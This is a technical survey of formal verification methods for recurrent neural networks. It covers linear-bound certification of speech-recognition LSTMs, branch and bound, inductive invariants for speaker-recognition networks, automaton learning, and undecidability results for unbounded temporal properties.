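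The logarithm complicates this because it isn't defined for negative numbers. If x lies between 0.1 and 1, the tangent to x² at the midpoint falls to −0.19 at x = 0.1, although x² is never negative. PROVER then moves the point of contact closer to 0.1 until the line stays just above zero.

When Ryou and colleagues replaced these lines with plain intervals, the share of spoken digits that PROVER certified with one pair of planes per product fell from 86% to 61% at −90 dB, and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB.

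They tested two networks:

| | Spoken digits | Spoken commands |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 35 |
| Samples per frame, at 8 kHz | 256 (a new frame every 200) | 1,024 |
| Frequency bands | 10 | 10 |
| First layer | 40 ReLUs | 50 ReLUs |
| LSTM layers | 2 × 32 units | 2 × 50 units |
| Accuracy | 83.6% | 80% |

The digit recordings averaged 14.7 frames, or a little under 0.4 seconds. If the command network's frames don't overlap, a one-second recording has about eight.

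The certified percentages are shares of the recordings that the network classifies correctly without perturbation. The network classifies 83.6% of the digits correctly, and 86% of those were certified at −90 dB, so about 72% of all digit recordings would be both correct and certified. At −70 dB, the optimised version certified about twice as many digits as the version with one pair of planes. For the commands, the optimised version certified 75% at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. Commands are harder partly because the verifier must prove that the correct word scores higher than 34 others instead of nine.

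The 2025 paper repeated the experiment with PROVER's single planes and compared them with DeepPrism's. The last column is for a version of DeepPrism that, like PROVER's optimised version, mixes several planes. It takes them from 16 smaller rectangles as well as the whole one:

| Recordings | Level | PROVER, single planes | DeepPrism, single planes | DeepPrism, mixed planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
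| Digits | −90 dB | 86% | 88% | 91% |
| Digits | −80 dB | 70% | 72% | 85% |
| Commands | −100 dB | 44% | 46% | 67% |
| Commands | −90 dB | 14% | 14% | 30% |
| Commands | −80 dB | 3% | 3% | 6% |

With single planes, the new objective gained at most two percentage points at these levels, and three for digits at −85 dB. Mixing planes gained more but took much longer. With single planes, PROVER took about 22 seconds for a digit and 18 for a command, and DeepPrism was slightly faster. Mixed planes took 251 to 292 seconds for the digits in the table and 458 to 682 for the commands.

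Even the best of these results concerns very quiet noise. At −80 dB, a perturbation of about three units in a full-range 16-bit recording, the method failed to certify 94% of the commands. This failure doesn't show that the noise changes the classifier's answers. The certificates also cover only additive noise, not a change of speaker, an echo or faster speech.

### The comparison with POPQORN, and longer sequences

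POPQORN was too slow for the speech networks, so Ryou and colleagues compared it with PROVER on images of handwritten digits, each cut into seven frames. They used an LSTM with 32 units and an accuracy of 96.5%, and tested only ten images. For perturbations of the first frame, PROVER took an average of 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 seconds in its optimised version, while POPQORN took 2,160 seconds. Both versions of PROVER also certified larger radii than POPQORN at every frame. All three methods certified smaller radii for early frames than for late ones, because the error from an early frame passes through more steps.

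When every frame may change, the certified share falls quickly with length. These results are for single-layer LSTMs with 32 units:

| Method | ε | 4 frames | 7 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVER, single planes | 0.010 | 89% | 56% |
| PROVER, optimised | 0.010 | 91% | 63% |
| PROVER, single planes (2025 rerun) | 0.012 | 45% | 14% |
| DeepPrism, single planes | 0.012 | 83% | 53% |
| DeepPrism, mixed planes | 0.014 | 72% | 32% |

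On this task DeepPrism's single planes were a large improvement, unlike on speech, and took only about 12% longer than PROVER's at seven frames. Even so, three extra frames cost every method at least 28 percentage points. (These too are separately trained networks, so the comparison is rough.)

With more layers, PROVER certified fewer images using single planes but more using its optimised version. With four frames and ε = 0.01, the single planes certified 89% of images for one LSTM layer, 73% for two and 65% for three. The optimised version certified 91%, 92% and 95%. Ryou and colleagues suggest that extra layers give the optimiser more weights to adjust.

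The longest sequence length that the 2025 paper states is seven frames. Its rerun of PROVER on spoken digits gives the same 86% and 70% as the original experiment, which suggests that the rerun used a similar network and recordings of about 15 frames.

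## Splitting into cases to recover lost precision

Branch and bound is a compromise between linear bounds and exact methods. It starts with the fast linear bounds and splits into cases only where they are too loose to prove the property.

If the verifier can't prove from the bounds that the margin is positive, it picks a neuron whose pre-activation lies between l and u, and splits this interval at a point p. One subproblem covers the runs where the pre-activation lies between l and p, and the other covers those where it lies between p and u. Every run belongs to at least one subproblem, so the property is true if the verifier can prove it for both. If it can't prove the property for one of them, it splits that subproblem at another neuron, which produces a tree of subproblems.

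After each cut, new bounds may show that some other ReLU is always active or always inactive within that subproblem. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that the verifier then never needs to cut that ReLU there, which saves a lot of time. The tree can still grow exponentially, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers rely heavily on rules of thumb to limit the number of cuts.

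A verifier can also split the input ranges instead of the neurons. This works well for a network with five inputs, but a sequence of 20 frames with 40 readings each has 800 inputs, and halving each range once gives 2^800 boxes.

### Where to cut

The best place to cut a ReLU's input interval is zero. If the pre-activation lies between −1 and 2, the triangle relaxation has an area of 1. A cut at zero leaves no gap in either part, because the ReLU is linear on each side. A cut at 1 would leave a triangle of area ½ over the interval from −1 to 1.

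A tanh curve has no such point, and cutting it at zero can be almost useless. The table gives the total area between the best upper and lower lines for a pre-activation between −0.1 and 4:

| Cut | Total area |
|---|---|
| None | 2.09 |
| At 0 | 1.86 |
| In the middle, at 1.95 | 0.64 |
| At 1.24 | 0.38 |

The curve rises steeply at first and is nearly flat beyond 2. The best cut separates these two parts, whereas a cut at zero leaves them together. Cutting never makes the relaxation exact, but halving a short interval reduces the largest gap to about a quarter of its previous size.

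Lin and Hong cut plain networks at zero. For LSTMs, they choose the cut with the smallest total relaxation area. They point out that this rule can't increase the area, since a cut at either end of the interval is the same as no cut. A smaller area usually, but not always, improves the bound on the margin. They consider cutting only neurons whose interval includes zero, even for tanh. This can exclude useful cuts, because a tanh whose input lies between 0.1 and 4 still has a relaxation area of 1.63.

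### Why early cuts help more

Splitting into cases at one step can tighten the bounds at every later step. One example is the running total h_t = max(0, h_{t−1} + x_t) with h_0 = 0, where x_1 is between −1 and 1 and x_2 is between −0.5 and −0.1. The pre-activation lies between −1 and 1 at step 1 and between −0.5 and 0.9 at step 2. Both ranges cross zero, so both ReLUs need a relaxation.

If the verifier splits the step 1 pre-activation at zero, h_1 = 0 in the negative half. The step 2 pre-activation then lies between −0.5 and −0.1, so the step 2 ReLU is inactive and neither ReLU needs a relaxation. In the positive half, only the step 2 ReLU needs a relaxation. If the verifier splits step 2 first, the step 1 ReLU still needs a relaxation in both halves.

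Lin and Hong recompute the bounds for all later steps after each cut. They illustrate the effect with made-up numbers for a two-step network. Before any cut, the correct class has a lower bound of 0.18 and the best other class has an upper bound of 0.21, so verification fails. After one cut at step 1, these bounds are 0.23 and 0.19 in the positive half and 0.27 and 0.17 in the negative half. Verification succeeds in both halves, although another neuron at step 2 still has an interval that includes zero.

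The same idea applies to the state of a controlled system. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies memoryless controllers by unrolling the controller and its environment over T steps. Besides splitting neurons, its algorithm can split one coordinate of the state at a chosen step, which tightens the bounds on every part of the environment's equations that uses that coordinate.

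### Choosing five neurons

A network with 64 units that reads 32 frames has 2,048 places to cut, counting each unit once per step. Lin and Hong rank them with SHAP, which divides the credit for a network's output among its parts, to estimate how much each hidden unit at each step contributes to the correct class's score. They keep the five highest-ranked units whose intervals include zero and cut the earliest of these first. A poor ranking can lead to wasted cuts, but the certificate is still valid if verification succeeds.

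The limit is 31 cuts, which is exactly enough to cut all five neurons in every branch. The first neuron needs one cut, the second needs two (one in each half), and so on, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31. If some branch still fails after that, the answer is "unknown".

The experiments used the first 50 samples of each dataset, with an ℓ2 perturbation at every step. For each sample, Lin and Hong raised ε from 0.005 towards 0.1 in steps of 0.001 until POPQORN's linear bounds failed. They then tried branch and bound at that ε and counted the sample as "recovered" if it passed.

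A recovered sample therefore has a larger certified radius, but the count doesn't show how much larger, and the gain could be less than 0.001. The test may also be harder on long sequences. If the linear bounds fail at 0.005, where the sweep begins, the largest radius they can certify may be far below that, and the cuts have to raise it all the way to 0.005.

These are the numbers recovered on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that the team cut into sequences. In every setting shown, the linear bounds failed on all 50 samples at some point in the sweep:

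| Steps | 64 ReLU units | 64 tanh units | 16 tanh units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 30 | 35 |
| 12 | 26 | 15 | 34 |
| 24 | 12 | 11 | 21 |
| 32 | 12 | 4 | 16 |

On handwritten digits recorded as pen strokes, the method recovered 10, 6, 7 and 3 samples for networks with 64 ReLU units at lengths of 30, 35, 40 and 45. For networks with 128 tanh units, it recovered none at lengths 35 and 40. Differences of a few samples mean little, because they may reflect chance variation in how each network trained.

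The LSTM experiments used images of handwritten digits and much shorter sequences. Here the linear bounds sometimes passed the whole sweep, so the table also gives the number of samples on which they failed:

| Frames | 8 units, failed | 8 units, recovered | 32 units, failed | 32 units, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 22 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 49 | 38 | 34 | 23 |
| 4 | 50 | 23 | 50 | 18 |
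| 7 | 50 | 15 | 50 | 8 |

Lin and Hong say that recoveries rose from one frame to two because there were more failures to recover. With 8 units, this explains only part of the increase, since failures rose by 9 and recoveries by 16. With 32 units, the share of failures recovered fell with each increase in length, from 88% to 68%, 36% and 16%.

Branch and bound always took longer than the linear bounds alone, and it added more time for tanh than for ReLU. After a split, the verifier has to find new bounding lines for a tanh in each half of its input range, whereas a ReLU split at zero is exactly linear in each half.

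### Why a fixed number of cuts achieves less over a longer horizon

Lin and Hong attribute the fall to the relaxation error that each extra step adds while the number of cuts stays the same. With 64 units per step, five neurons are about 1% of the possible places to cut at 8 steps and 0.24% at 32 steps.

Raising the limit in proportion to T may not be enough. In the earlier network whose output z is always 0, relaxing the unit y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) adds ½ to the linear bound on z at every step, so the bound guarantees that z never exceeds 2 only through step 4.

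Cutting y₁'s pre-activation at zero removes the error for that step, which then adds nothing to the bound. But the inputs at the next step are new, so y₁ needs another cut there, in both halves. To reach step T, the verifier must cut T − 4 steps in every branch:

| Horizon | Steps to cut | Total cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 | 31 |
| 14 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 24 | 20 | 1,048,575 |

A limit of 31 cuts therefore extends the proof from step 4 to step 9, and doubling the limit adds only about one more step.

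The growth is exponential because the verifier keeps the halves separate, although z is 0 in both. If it merged them after each step and kept only the fact that z is 0, it would need one cut per step. In most networks, merging loses precision because the merged set usually contains states that were in neither half.

### Cutting the products in an LSTM

Lin and Hong split only the inputs to the sigmoid and tanh gates in LSTMs. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, which can split any quantity that enters a nonlinear operation, including multiplication. For example, the cell state c_t enters both a tanh and the multiplication by the next forget gate, so splitting it once can tighten the bounds on both.

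GenBaB also uses the smallest total area to choose where to cut, but it calculates the best points in advance for a grid of intervals and stores them in a table. Building the table took 761 seconds for the LSTMs and is done only once per network. To decide which neuron to cut, GenBaB uses linear formulas saved from the first pass to estimate the new bound on the margin for each candidate, because computing every bound in full would take too long.

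After a cut, GenBaB narrows only the interval it cut and leaves the others unchanged. This saves time but loses the advantage of early cuts described above, because the intervals at later steps don't shrink.

Akinwande and colleagues also point out that linear bound propagation can't use the condition that defines each half of a split, so splitting may not tighten the bound at all. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is v = x, with x between −1 and 1, and the margin is x + 0.5. In the half where v ≥ 0, the margin is at least 0.5, but a verifier that takes the minimum over all x still gets −0.5.

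GenBaB handles this with a technique from an earlier method, β-CROWN. Since v is never negative in this half, subtracting βv for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the margin, so a lower bound on x + 0.5 − βv is also a lower bound on the margin. With β = 1 the expression is 0.5, which is the correct answer. In a real network, gradient descent searches for good values of β.

Shi and colleagues tested three LSTMs with up to 100 inputs each and a limit of 300 seconds per input. The digit network and its radius of 0.01 come from the PROVER experiments. The two photograph networks read four frames, and their radius is 1/255:

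| Method | Digits, 7 frames, 32 units | Photographs, 32 units | Photographs, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVER | 63 | 8 | 3 |
| Optimised linear bounds, no cuts | 82 | 16 | 9 |
| GenBaB | 84 | 20 | 14 |
| Inputs with no known counterexample | 98 | 100 | 100 |

The numbers for photographs are low partly because Shi and colleagues first removed every input that ordinary linear bounds could certify.

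On the digits, most of the improvement over PROVER came from better linear bounds, and the cuts added only two verified inputs. Cuts helped far more on some other networks, raising the number of verified inputs from 4 to 60 for a feed-forward network with sine activations and from 1 to 49 for a small vision transformer. Shi and colleagues suggest that where cuts gained little on feed-forward networks, the initial bounds were too loose for cuts to make up the difference. The same may be true of the LSTMs. None of these LSTMs read more than seven frames, so the results can't be used to predict performance over longer horizons.

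### Recurrent networks in the 2026 competition

GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition. The competition had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 queries. Apparently none of them used a recurrent network, though Ladner and colleagues list the network types for only most of the benchmarks.

Four benchmarks from the extended track have no published descriptions yet. Judging by their names, two use the collision-avoidance networks, which are feed-forward. A third concerns a model that predicts whether a speaker has finished talking. The model card for *Smart Turn Multimodal*, which shares the benchmark's name, describes a transformer encoder for the sound and a convolutional network for the video. Only α,β-CROWN and a tool called Vibecheck solved any of the benchmark's 50 queries, and each found counterexamples to all 50. The fourth concerns adaptive cruise control, and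 its network type is unknown.

The competition did include sequence data. In one benchmark, convolutional networks predict the remaining life of an aircraft component from a window of sensor readings, processing the whole window at once. Seven tools solved all 62 of the benchmark's queries.

Three of the competing tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV, support recurrent networks, according to their developers. They finished first, third and fifth in the regular track, but these rankings don't measure how well they handle a hidden state. Researchers still compare verifiers for recurrent networks mostly on networks they trained themselves.

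## Replacing the horizon by an invariant: speaker-recognition networks

The verifiers described so far work through every step up to the horizon, so the computation they need grows with T. Proof by induction replaces those T steps with two checks: that a statement about the hidden state is true at the start, and that if it is true before a step, it is still true after it, for every allowed input. A statement that passes both checks is true after any number of steps and is called an inductive invariant.

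The second check needs only one copy of the network, however long the sequence is. The hard part is finding a statement that passes both checks and is strong enough to prove the property.

### A snapshot of one step

Jacoby and colleagues built RnnVerify on this idea, for plain recurrent networks with ReLUs. They call each entry of the previous hidden state a memory unit. RnnVerify converts a question about T steps into a question about a single step, at an unknown time t:

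1. It replaces each stored value with an ordinary input m.
2. It adds an input t, which can be anything from 1 to T.
3. It requires every m to stay within the limits that the invariant sets at time t.
4. It asks Marabou, a verifier for feed-forward networks, whether the output can violate the property.

The resulting network has one more neuron than the original, which is the input t. By the paper's count, unrolling a layer of eight units for 20 steps would add 152 neurons.

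The running total h_t = max(0, h_{t−1} + x_t), with inputs between −3 and 3, illustrates the method. The proposed invariant is that the stored value m is at most 3(t − 1) at step t.

- **Start:** at t = 1 the stored value is 0, and 3(1 − 1) = 0.
- **Step:** if m ≤ 3(t − 1), the new total is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t. This becomes the stored value at step t + 1, where the limit is also 3t.
- **Property:** for t up to 5, m is at most 12, so the output is at most 15 and never reaches 16.

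For a horizon of 1,000 steps, the query has the same size and only the range of t changes. The output is then at most 3,000.

If Marabou finds no violation, the property holds for the recurrent network. A violation is inconclusive because the invariant is an over-approximation.

### Searching for the slope

RnnVerify doesn't need a person to supply the invariant. It assumes that each stored value lies between two straight lines, α_l(t − 1) and α_u(t − 1), and searches for the slopes α_l and α_u. With one memory unit, a binary search is enough. If a proposed upper line fails the step check, it is too low and the slope must rise. If it passes but doesn't prove the property, it is too high and the slope must fall. For the running total, a search between 0 and 8 goes as follows:

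| Slope | Largest new total | Limit at the next step | Step check | Largest output at t = 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4t − 1 | 4t | passes | 19 | too high |
| 2 | 2t + 1 | 2t | fails | – | too low |
| 3 | 3t | 3t | passes | 15 | proved |

Any slope from 3 up to, but not including, 3.25 would do.

With several memory units in a layer, each unit's bound can depend on the others. Take two units whose stored values are m₁ and m₂:

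- new m₁ = max(0, m₁ + m₂ − x)
- new m₂ = max(0, −m₁ + m₂ + x).

Suppose the upper slopes are 8 for m₁ and 0 for m₂. The first bound passes its step check, since 8(t − 1) + 3 is less than 8t. But m₂ can be positive, so its slope must rise to at least 3. The new m₁ can then be as large as 8(t − 1) + 3(t − 1) + 3 = 11t − 8, which is 25 at t = 3, above the limit of 24. Repairing the second bound has broken the first. (The paper raises the second slope only to 2, which is still too small for m₂ and doesn't yet break the first bound within the three steps considered.)

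The slope for m₁ must now be at least 3T, so it depends on the horizon. This is because m₁ adds up a quantity that may itself be growing, and a straight line can stay above such a curve only for a limited time.

RnnVerify therefore chooses all the slopes in a layer together, using a mixed-integer linear program that minimises the total gap between upper and lower slopes. The program needs a constraint for every time step up to T, so this part of the method does grow with the horizon, though it was never the bottleneck in the experiments. If the resulting invariant is too weak, RnnVerify adds constraints that force tighter slopes and solves the program again.

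A bound can also be true and still fail the step check. Jacoby and colleagues give an example with two layers, in which a second running total adds up the first, and they bound the second stored value by 9(t − 1) for five steps. The bound is true, because the stored value is at most 0, 3, 9, 18 and 30 at those steps, and the limits are 0, 9, 18, 27 and 36. At step 4, however, the invariants allow stored values of 9 and 27. An input of 3 then raises the first total to 12 and the second to 39, which exceeds 36. The second stored value can't be 27 at step 4, but an inductive proof can assume only the invariants. A slope of 12 passes the check, but it allows an output of 63 at step 5, when the true maximum is 45 and the property requires the output to stay below 60.

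### The speaker-recognition experiment

The team trained six networks to recognise which of 20 people is speaking. Each network reads frames of 40 numbers and has one or two recurrent layers, with two to eight memory units per layer, followed by five ordinary layers of 32 units. The tests used 25 random input vectors, each repeated at every step, and let every entry vary by up to 0.01, independently at each step. Testing each network on each vector at every horizon from 2 to 20 took 6 × 25 × 19 = 2,850 queries.

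RnnVerify reported proofs for 1,919 of them (67%) and was inconclusive on the other 931. The median query took 5.4 seconds, the mean was 49 seconds and the slowest took 95 minutes. Step checks in Marabou accounted for 85% of the time. The table gives the number of inputs proved robust, out of 25, at some of the horizons, and each network's total out of 475:

| Memory units | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | Total |
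|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 2 + 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 |
| 4 + 2 | 25 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 329 |
| 4 + 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 |

The success rate is 67% overall, but it falls sharply as the number of units increases. Half of the proofs come from the two networks with two units per layer, while the network with eight units in one layer has almost none beyond three steps.

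The paper attributes the decline over time to the straight-line bounds, which keep rising although the units' values usually don't. For example, if the running total is changed to h_t = max(0, 0.5h_{t−1} + x_t), again with inputs between −3 and 3, it never exceeds 6, because 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6. But it can reach 3 after the first step, so the bound needs a slope of at least 3. At step 20, the invariant therefore allows a stored value of 57 and an output of 31.5.

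In a separate run on a smaller network with a single hidden layer, RnnVerify solved a query with T = 180 in 2.5 seconds. RNSVerify, which unrolls the network, had not finished after 24 hours.

### How much the proofs cover

Each query compares the correct speaker only with the runner-up, the speaker with the second-highest score on the clean input. A proof shows that the runner-up can't outscore the correct speaker, but any of the 18 others still might.

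Tran and colleagues, whose star method checks for any change of speaker, repeated the tests. On the smaller network at T = 20, RnnVerify had reported all 25 inputs robust, but exact analysis found counterexamples for 12. The runner-up restriction could explain some of this disagreement. They also found that RnnVerify still reported all 25 inputs robust when every entry could move by 1, a hundred times the original radius, which the restriction explains less convincingly. Jacoby and colleagues had noticed a few irregular results, which they traced to numerical instability in the solvers. A program can implement a sound inductive argument incorrectly, so the 1,919 proofs and the run at T = 180 need independent confirmation.

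Over-approximate stars did much better on the larger networks, despite checking the stricter property. With eight memory units and T = 20, they proved 17 inputs robust, against RnnVerify's two. Over all 2,850 queries, the version with accurate bounds proved 2,463. (By Tran and colleagues' count RnnVerify proved 2,191, which is more than the original paper reports.)

RnnVerify's invariants also depend on having a last step. Without one, a line with a positive slope eventually passes any fixed bound. Only a slope of zero gives a limit that holds for all t, as with the lower bound of 0 on the running total. A slope of zero would be useless as an upper bound here, because both lines start from 0 at t = 1 and the stored value would have to stay at 0. For the total that halves at each step, a bound of 6 holds at every step, but it doesn't have the form α(t − 1).

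### Growing a set until no step leaves it

Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, look for invariants that do not depend on time. They represent sets of states as polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. They start with a polytope P of states and compute every state that one step can reach from it. If all of these lie inside P, P is an inductive invariant and they stop. Otherwise, they enlarge P to include the new states and try again, unless P now includes unsafe states.

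This process may never end. For the total that halves at each step, starting from 0, the successive sets are the intervals from 0 to 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 and so on. They approach 6 without reaching it, so every set needs enlarging. A larger guess, such as the interval from 0 to 7, would work at once, because from any total in that interval the next total is at most 6.5.

Widening, the standard remedy, discards constraints to guarantee that the process ends, but the resulting set can be too large to prove anything. Zhang and colleagues instead move each face of P outwards until P includes the new states. If P becomes unsafe, they give up on that starting set, compute one more step exactly and try again from there.

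They tested this on networks that neuroscientists use as models of decision-making. In the task, a person watches a cloud of moving dots and then reports whether it drifted left or right. The network has seven hidden units and runs for 110 steps: 10 of waiting, 50 of noisy evidence and 50 in which it gives its answer. Each phase has different inputs, so each needs its own invariant. The main property was that the network chooses the matching direction if every piece of evidence lies within a given range, all positive or all negative.

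There were 30 ranges, and each had a time limit of 100 minutes. Interval bounds settled 19 of them, and the remaining 11 were harder. The table gives the number of ranges that each method settled:

| Method | Easy ranges (19) | Hard, positive (8) | Hard, negative (3) | All (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact polytopes, with interval shortcuts | 19 | 4 | 0 | 23 |
| The same, with invariants | 19 | 8 | 0 | 27 |
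| Exact stars (NNV) | 16 | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| Over-approximation (NNV) | 19 | 3 | 3 | 25 |

On the hard positive ranges, the number of polytopes grew very quickly, but an invariant removed the need to follow them all. On the three negative ranges, the polytopes became too complicated, with about 100,000 faces within 15 steps. NNV settled these three ranges in half a second on average because it uses star sets, which don't need an explicit list of faces.

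A second property required that one strong piece of contrary evidence not reverse the choice. For this property, exact stars settled 29 of 48 cases and the invariant method settled 23.

If an invariant covers every state in the evidence phase, the proof holds for any number of steps in that phase. If the method had to follow some states exactly to the end, the proof applies only to the 50 steps tested. Either proof is rigorous apart from rounding errors, which the paper considers insignificant. A tool that avoids rounding by using exact arithmetic took more than 20 hours on variants of the main property.

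### Learning an automaton that stands in for the network

For networks that read symbols and answer yes or no, another approach is to learn a simpler machine, a finite automaton, that behaves similarly. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, moves between them as it reads symbols, and accepts a word if it finishes in an accepting state. It can read words of any length, and if the specification is also an automaton, standard algorithms can decide whether the learned automaton accepts any word that the specification forbids.

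The method first appeared in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020). Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, give the fuller version, which repeats four steps:

1. Run the network on chosen words and build an automaton that agrees with its answers so far.
2. Check whether this automaton accepts any forbidden word.
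3. If it does, run the network on that word. If the network also accepts it, report a counterexample. If not, use the word to correct the automaton.
4. If it doesn't, test random words to see whether the network accepts any that the automaton rejects. Use any such word to correct the automaton. If there is none, report that the property is satisfied.

A reported counterexample is certain, because the network has actually accepted a forbidden word. Since step 4 only tests a sample, "satisfied" is a statistical claim that, with a stated confidence, the network accepts forbidden words with less than a stated probability. *On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* describes a related method with the same asymmetry. The method learns an automaton for the violations and, if it finds none, gives an upper bound on the probability that the network violates the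 requirement.

The main experiments set both the error probability and the chance of a wrong "satisfied" verdict at 0.05%. If the network and the automaton disagreed in this way on at least 0.05% of words, the chance that none of 16,600 random words would reveal it is at most 0.9995^16,600, or about 0.025%. Later rounds test slightly more words to keep the total chance of a wrong "satisfied" verdict below 0.05%.

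The words come from a random process that stops with a fixed probability after each letter, so long words are rare. If that probability is 5%, the average word has 19 letters and only about 0.004% of words have 200 or more. A network could be wrong on every word of 200 letters or more and still meet the 0.05% limit. So although the method accepts words of any length, it guarantees almost nothing about very long ones.

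The loop may also never finish. Bollig shows that recurrent networks can imitate every probabilistic automaton, including those that recognise sets of words no finite automaton can. No finite automaton exactly matches a network that imitates one of these.

### Counterexamples and edited words

Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained 30 LSTMs to imitate random automata and checked them against 138 specifications, with a limit of ten minutes each:

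| Method | Violations found | Average time (s) | Average counterexample length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 | 111 |
| Learn an automaton first, then check it | 30 | 444 | 7 |
| Alternate learning and checking | 109 | 21 | 11 |

Alternating was much faster than random testing and found much shorter counterexamples, but it missed at least 13 violations that random testing found.

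The learned automaton can also show how to extend a counterexample. In one case, the word *abcee* began with a loop, *abce*, that returned the automaton to its starting state. The team repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final *e*, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting word. They found similar families for 81 of the 109 counterexamples. The errors on the words they ran are certain, but it is a conjecture that the pattern continues beyond 100 repetitions.

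Automata also describe inserted and deleted symbols naturally, while fixed-length methods handle them badly. A single automaton can accept exactly the words within r insertions, deletions or substitutions of a given word, so there is no need to list them. The team tested distances from 1 to 5 on words of 50 to 500 letters. On two simple languages, where the only edits were substitutions, their method took an average of 16 seconds and reported every network robust. Direct sampling took 24 seconds.

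These robustness results had an error limit of 1%, which is very weak because the formal definition measures harmful edits as a share of all words, not of the words near the original. About 2.4 million words lie within five substitutions of a given 50-letter word over a two-letter alphabet, but a random 50-letter word has less than a one in a hundred million chance of being one of them. The network could misclassify all of them and still count as robust. For the two comparison methods, the team sampled only edited versions of the word, which gives a percentage that describes the word's neighbourhood.

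## Properties that must hold for ever: a cart-pole controller

In the cart-pole task, a standard control problem, the controller pushes a cart left or right at every step to keep a pole hinged to it from falling. A step usually lasts 0.02 seconds, so a proof for 20 steps covers 0.4 seconds. The useful property is that the pole stays near upright at every step, however long the run lasts.

Hosseini and colleagues tried to prove this for three recurrent controllers, and also studied which temporal properties an algorithm can decide. Their theory covers systems whose network, environment and starting states can all be described by a finite number of linear pieces. ReLU networks meet this condition, but the physics of a pole does not, because it involves sines and cosines.

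### Why bounded properties are decidable

A property is bounded if it refers to a fixed number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues prove that one algorithm can decide every bounded property of every piecewise-linear system. The formula for such a property reduces to linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not", as in the logic of Liang and colleagues.

The verifier then adds the negation of the formula to the constraints for one run and calls a MILP solver, as in the earlier unrolling method. If the constraints for one step use m variables, those for t steps use at most (t + 1)m. The number of binary variables is finite, so the solver always finishes.

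The verifier has to check the formula as a whole. Suppose a cart can start at position 0 or position 1. Every start satisfies "the position is at most 0 or at least 1", but neither half is true of every start. A verifier that checked the halves separately would wrongly conclude that the formula fails.

### A computer inside a recurrent network

Unbounded properties are undecidable because a recurrent network can run any computer program, given enough steps. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved this in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* for units that apply sat(z), which clips z to the range [0, 1]. Two ReLUs give the same function, since sat(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

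The proof simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Cutting the tape at the reading position gives two stacks of 0s and 1s, and the machine needs only the top of each. Siegelmann and Sontag store a whole stack as one fraction q in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1:

| Operation | Formula |
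|---|---|
| Put 0 on top | q/4 + 1/4 |
| Put 1 on top | q/4 + 3/4 |
| Read the top symbol | sat(4q − 2) |
| Remove the top symbol s | 4q − 2s − 1 |
| Test for an empty stack | sat(4q), which is 0 only if the stack is empty |

For example, a stack with a 1 on top of a 0 has q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Reading it gives sat(5/4) = 1. Removing the 1 gives 13/4 − 2 − 1 = 1/4, which is the stack that holds a single 0. In base 4, a stack with 0 on top always has q below 1/2 and a stack with 1 on top always has q of at least 3/4, so one fixed formula can use this gap to tell them apart. In base 2, the values for the two kinds of stack could be arbitrarily close.

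A network of 1,058 such units can run any program. One of its units stays at 0 while the program runs and changes to 1 if the program halts. The property "this unit is always 0" is therefore true exactly when the program never halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. The network can output the unit's value as its action, which makes the property a statement about the environment.

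This network goes on computing long after its input ends, unlike a language model, for example. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) studied ReLU networks that must answer as soon as they have read the last symbol. Such a network can still store an input of any length in one hidden unit. With nine symbols numbered 1 to 9, the update h → 10h + s turns the sequence 3, 1, 4 into the number 314. Even for these networks, no algorithm can decide whether some word scores above a given threshold. Hosseini and colleagues cite this work in their own proof, in the full version of their paper.

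The same theorem limits the automaton-based checks of the previous section. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses it to prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a network accepts a word that a given automaton also accepts. Limiting the length of words again makes a problem decidable. Chen and colleagues show that finding the highest-scoring word becomes NP-complete if the word's length is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

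All these constructions need numbers with unlimited digits. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that halting is decidable for networks whose units output only 0 or 1, because such networks have finitely many states. A program that stores each hidden unit in 32 bits also has finitely many states, but with 32 hidden units there are 2^1024, too many to list.

### What the theorem leaves open

Proofs about particular systems remain possible. For example, z = 0 is an invariant of the earlier network whose output z never leaves 0, and one step of computation confirms it.

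A verifier can eventually find any violation of an "always" property by checking step 1, then step 2 and so on. But no sound method can prove the property for every system where it is true. If one existed, a verifier could run it alongside the search for violations and would always get an answer from one or the other, which the theorem shows is impossible.

Hosseini and colleagues combine three partial methods. Each may return "unknown":

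| Method | Can prove | Can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Finite paths | eventually, until | always, until |
| Repeating paths (lassos) | nothing | eventually, until |
| Invariants | always | eventually, until |

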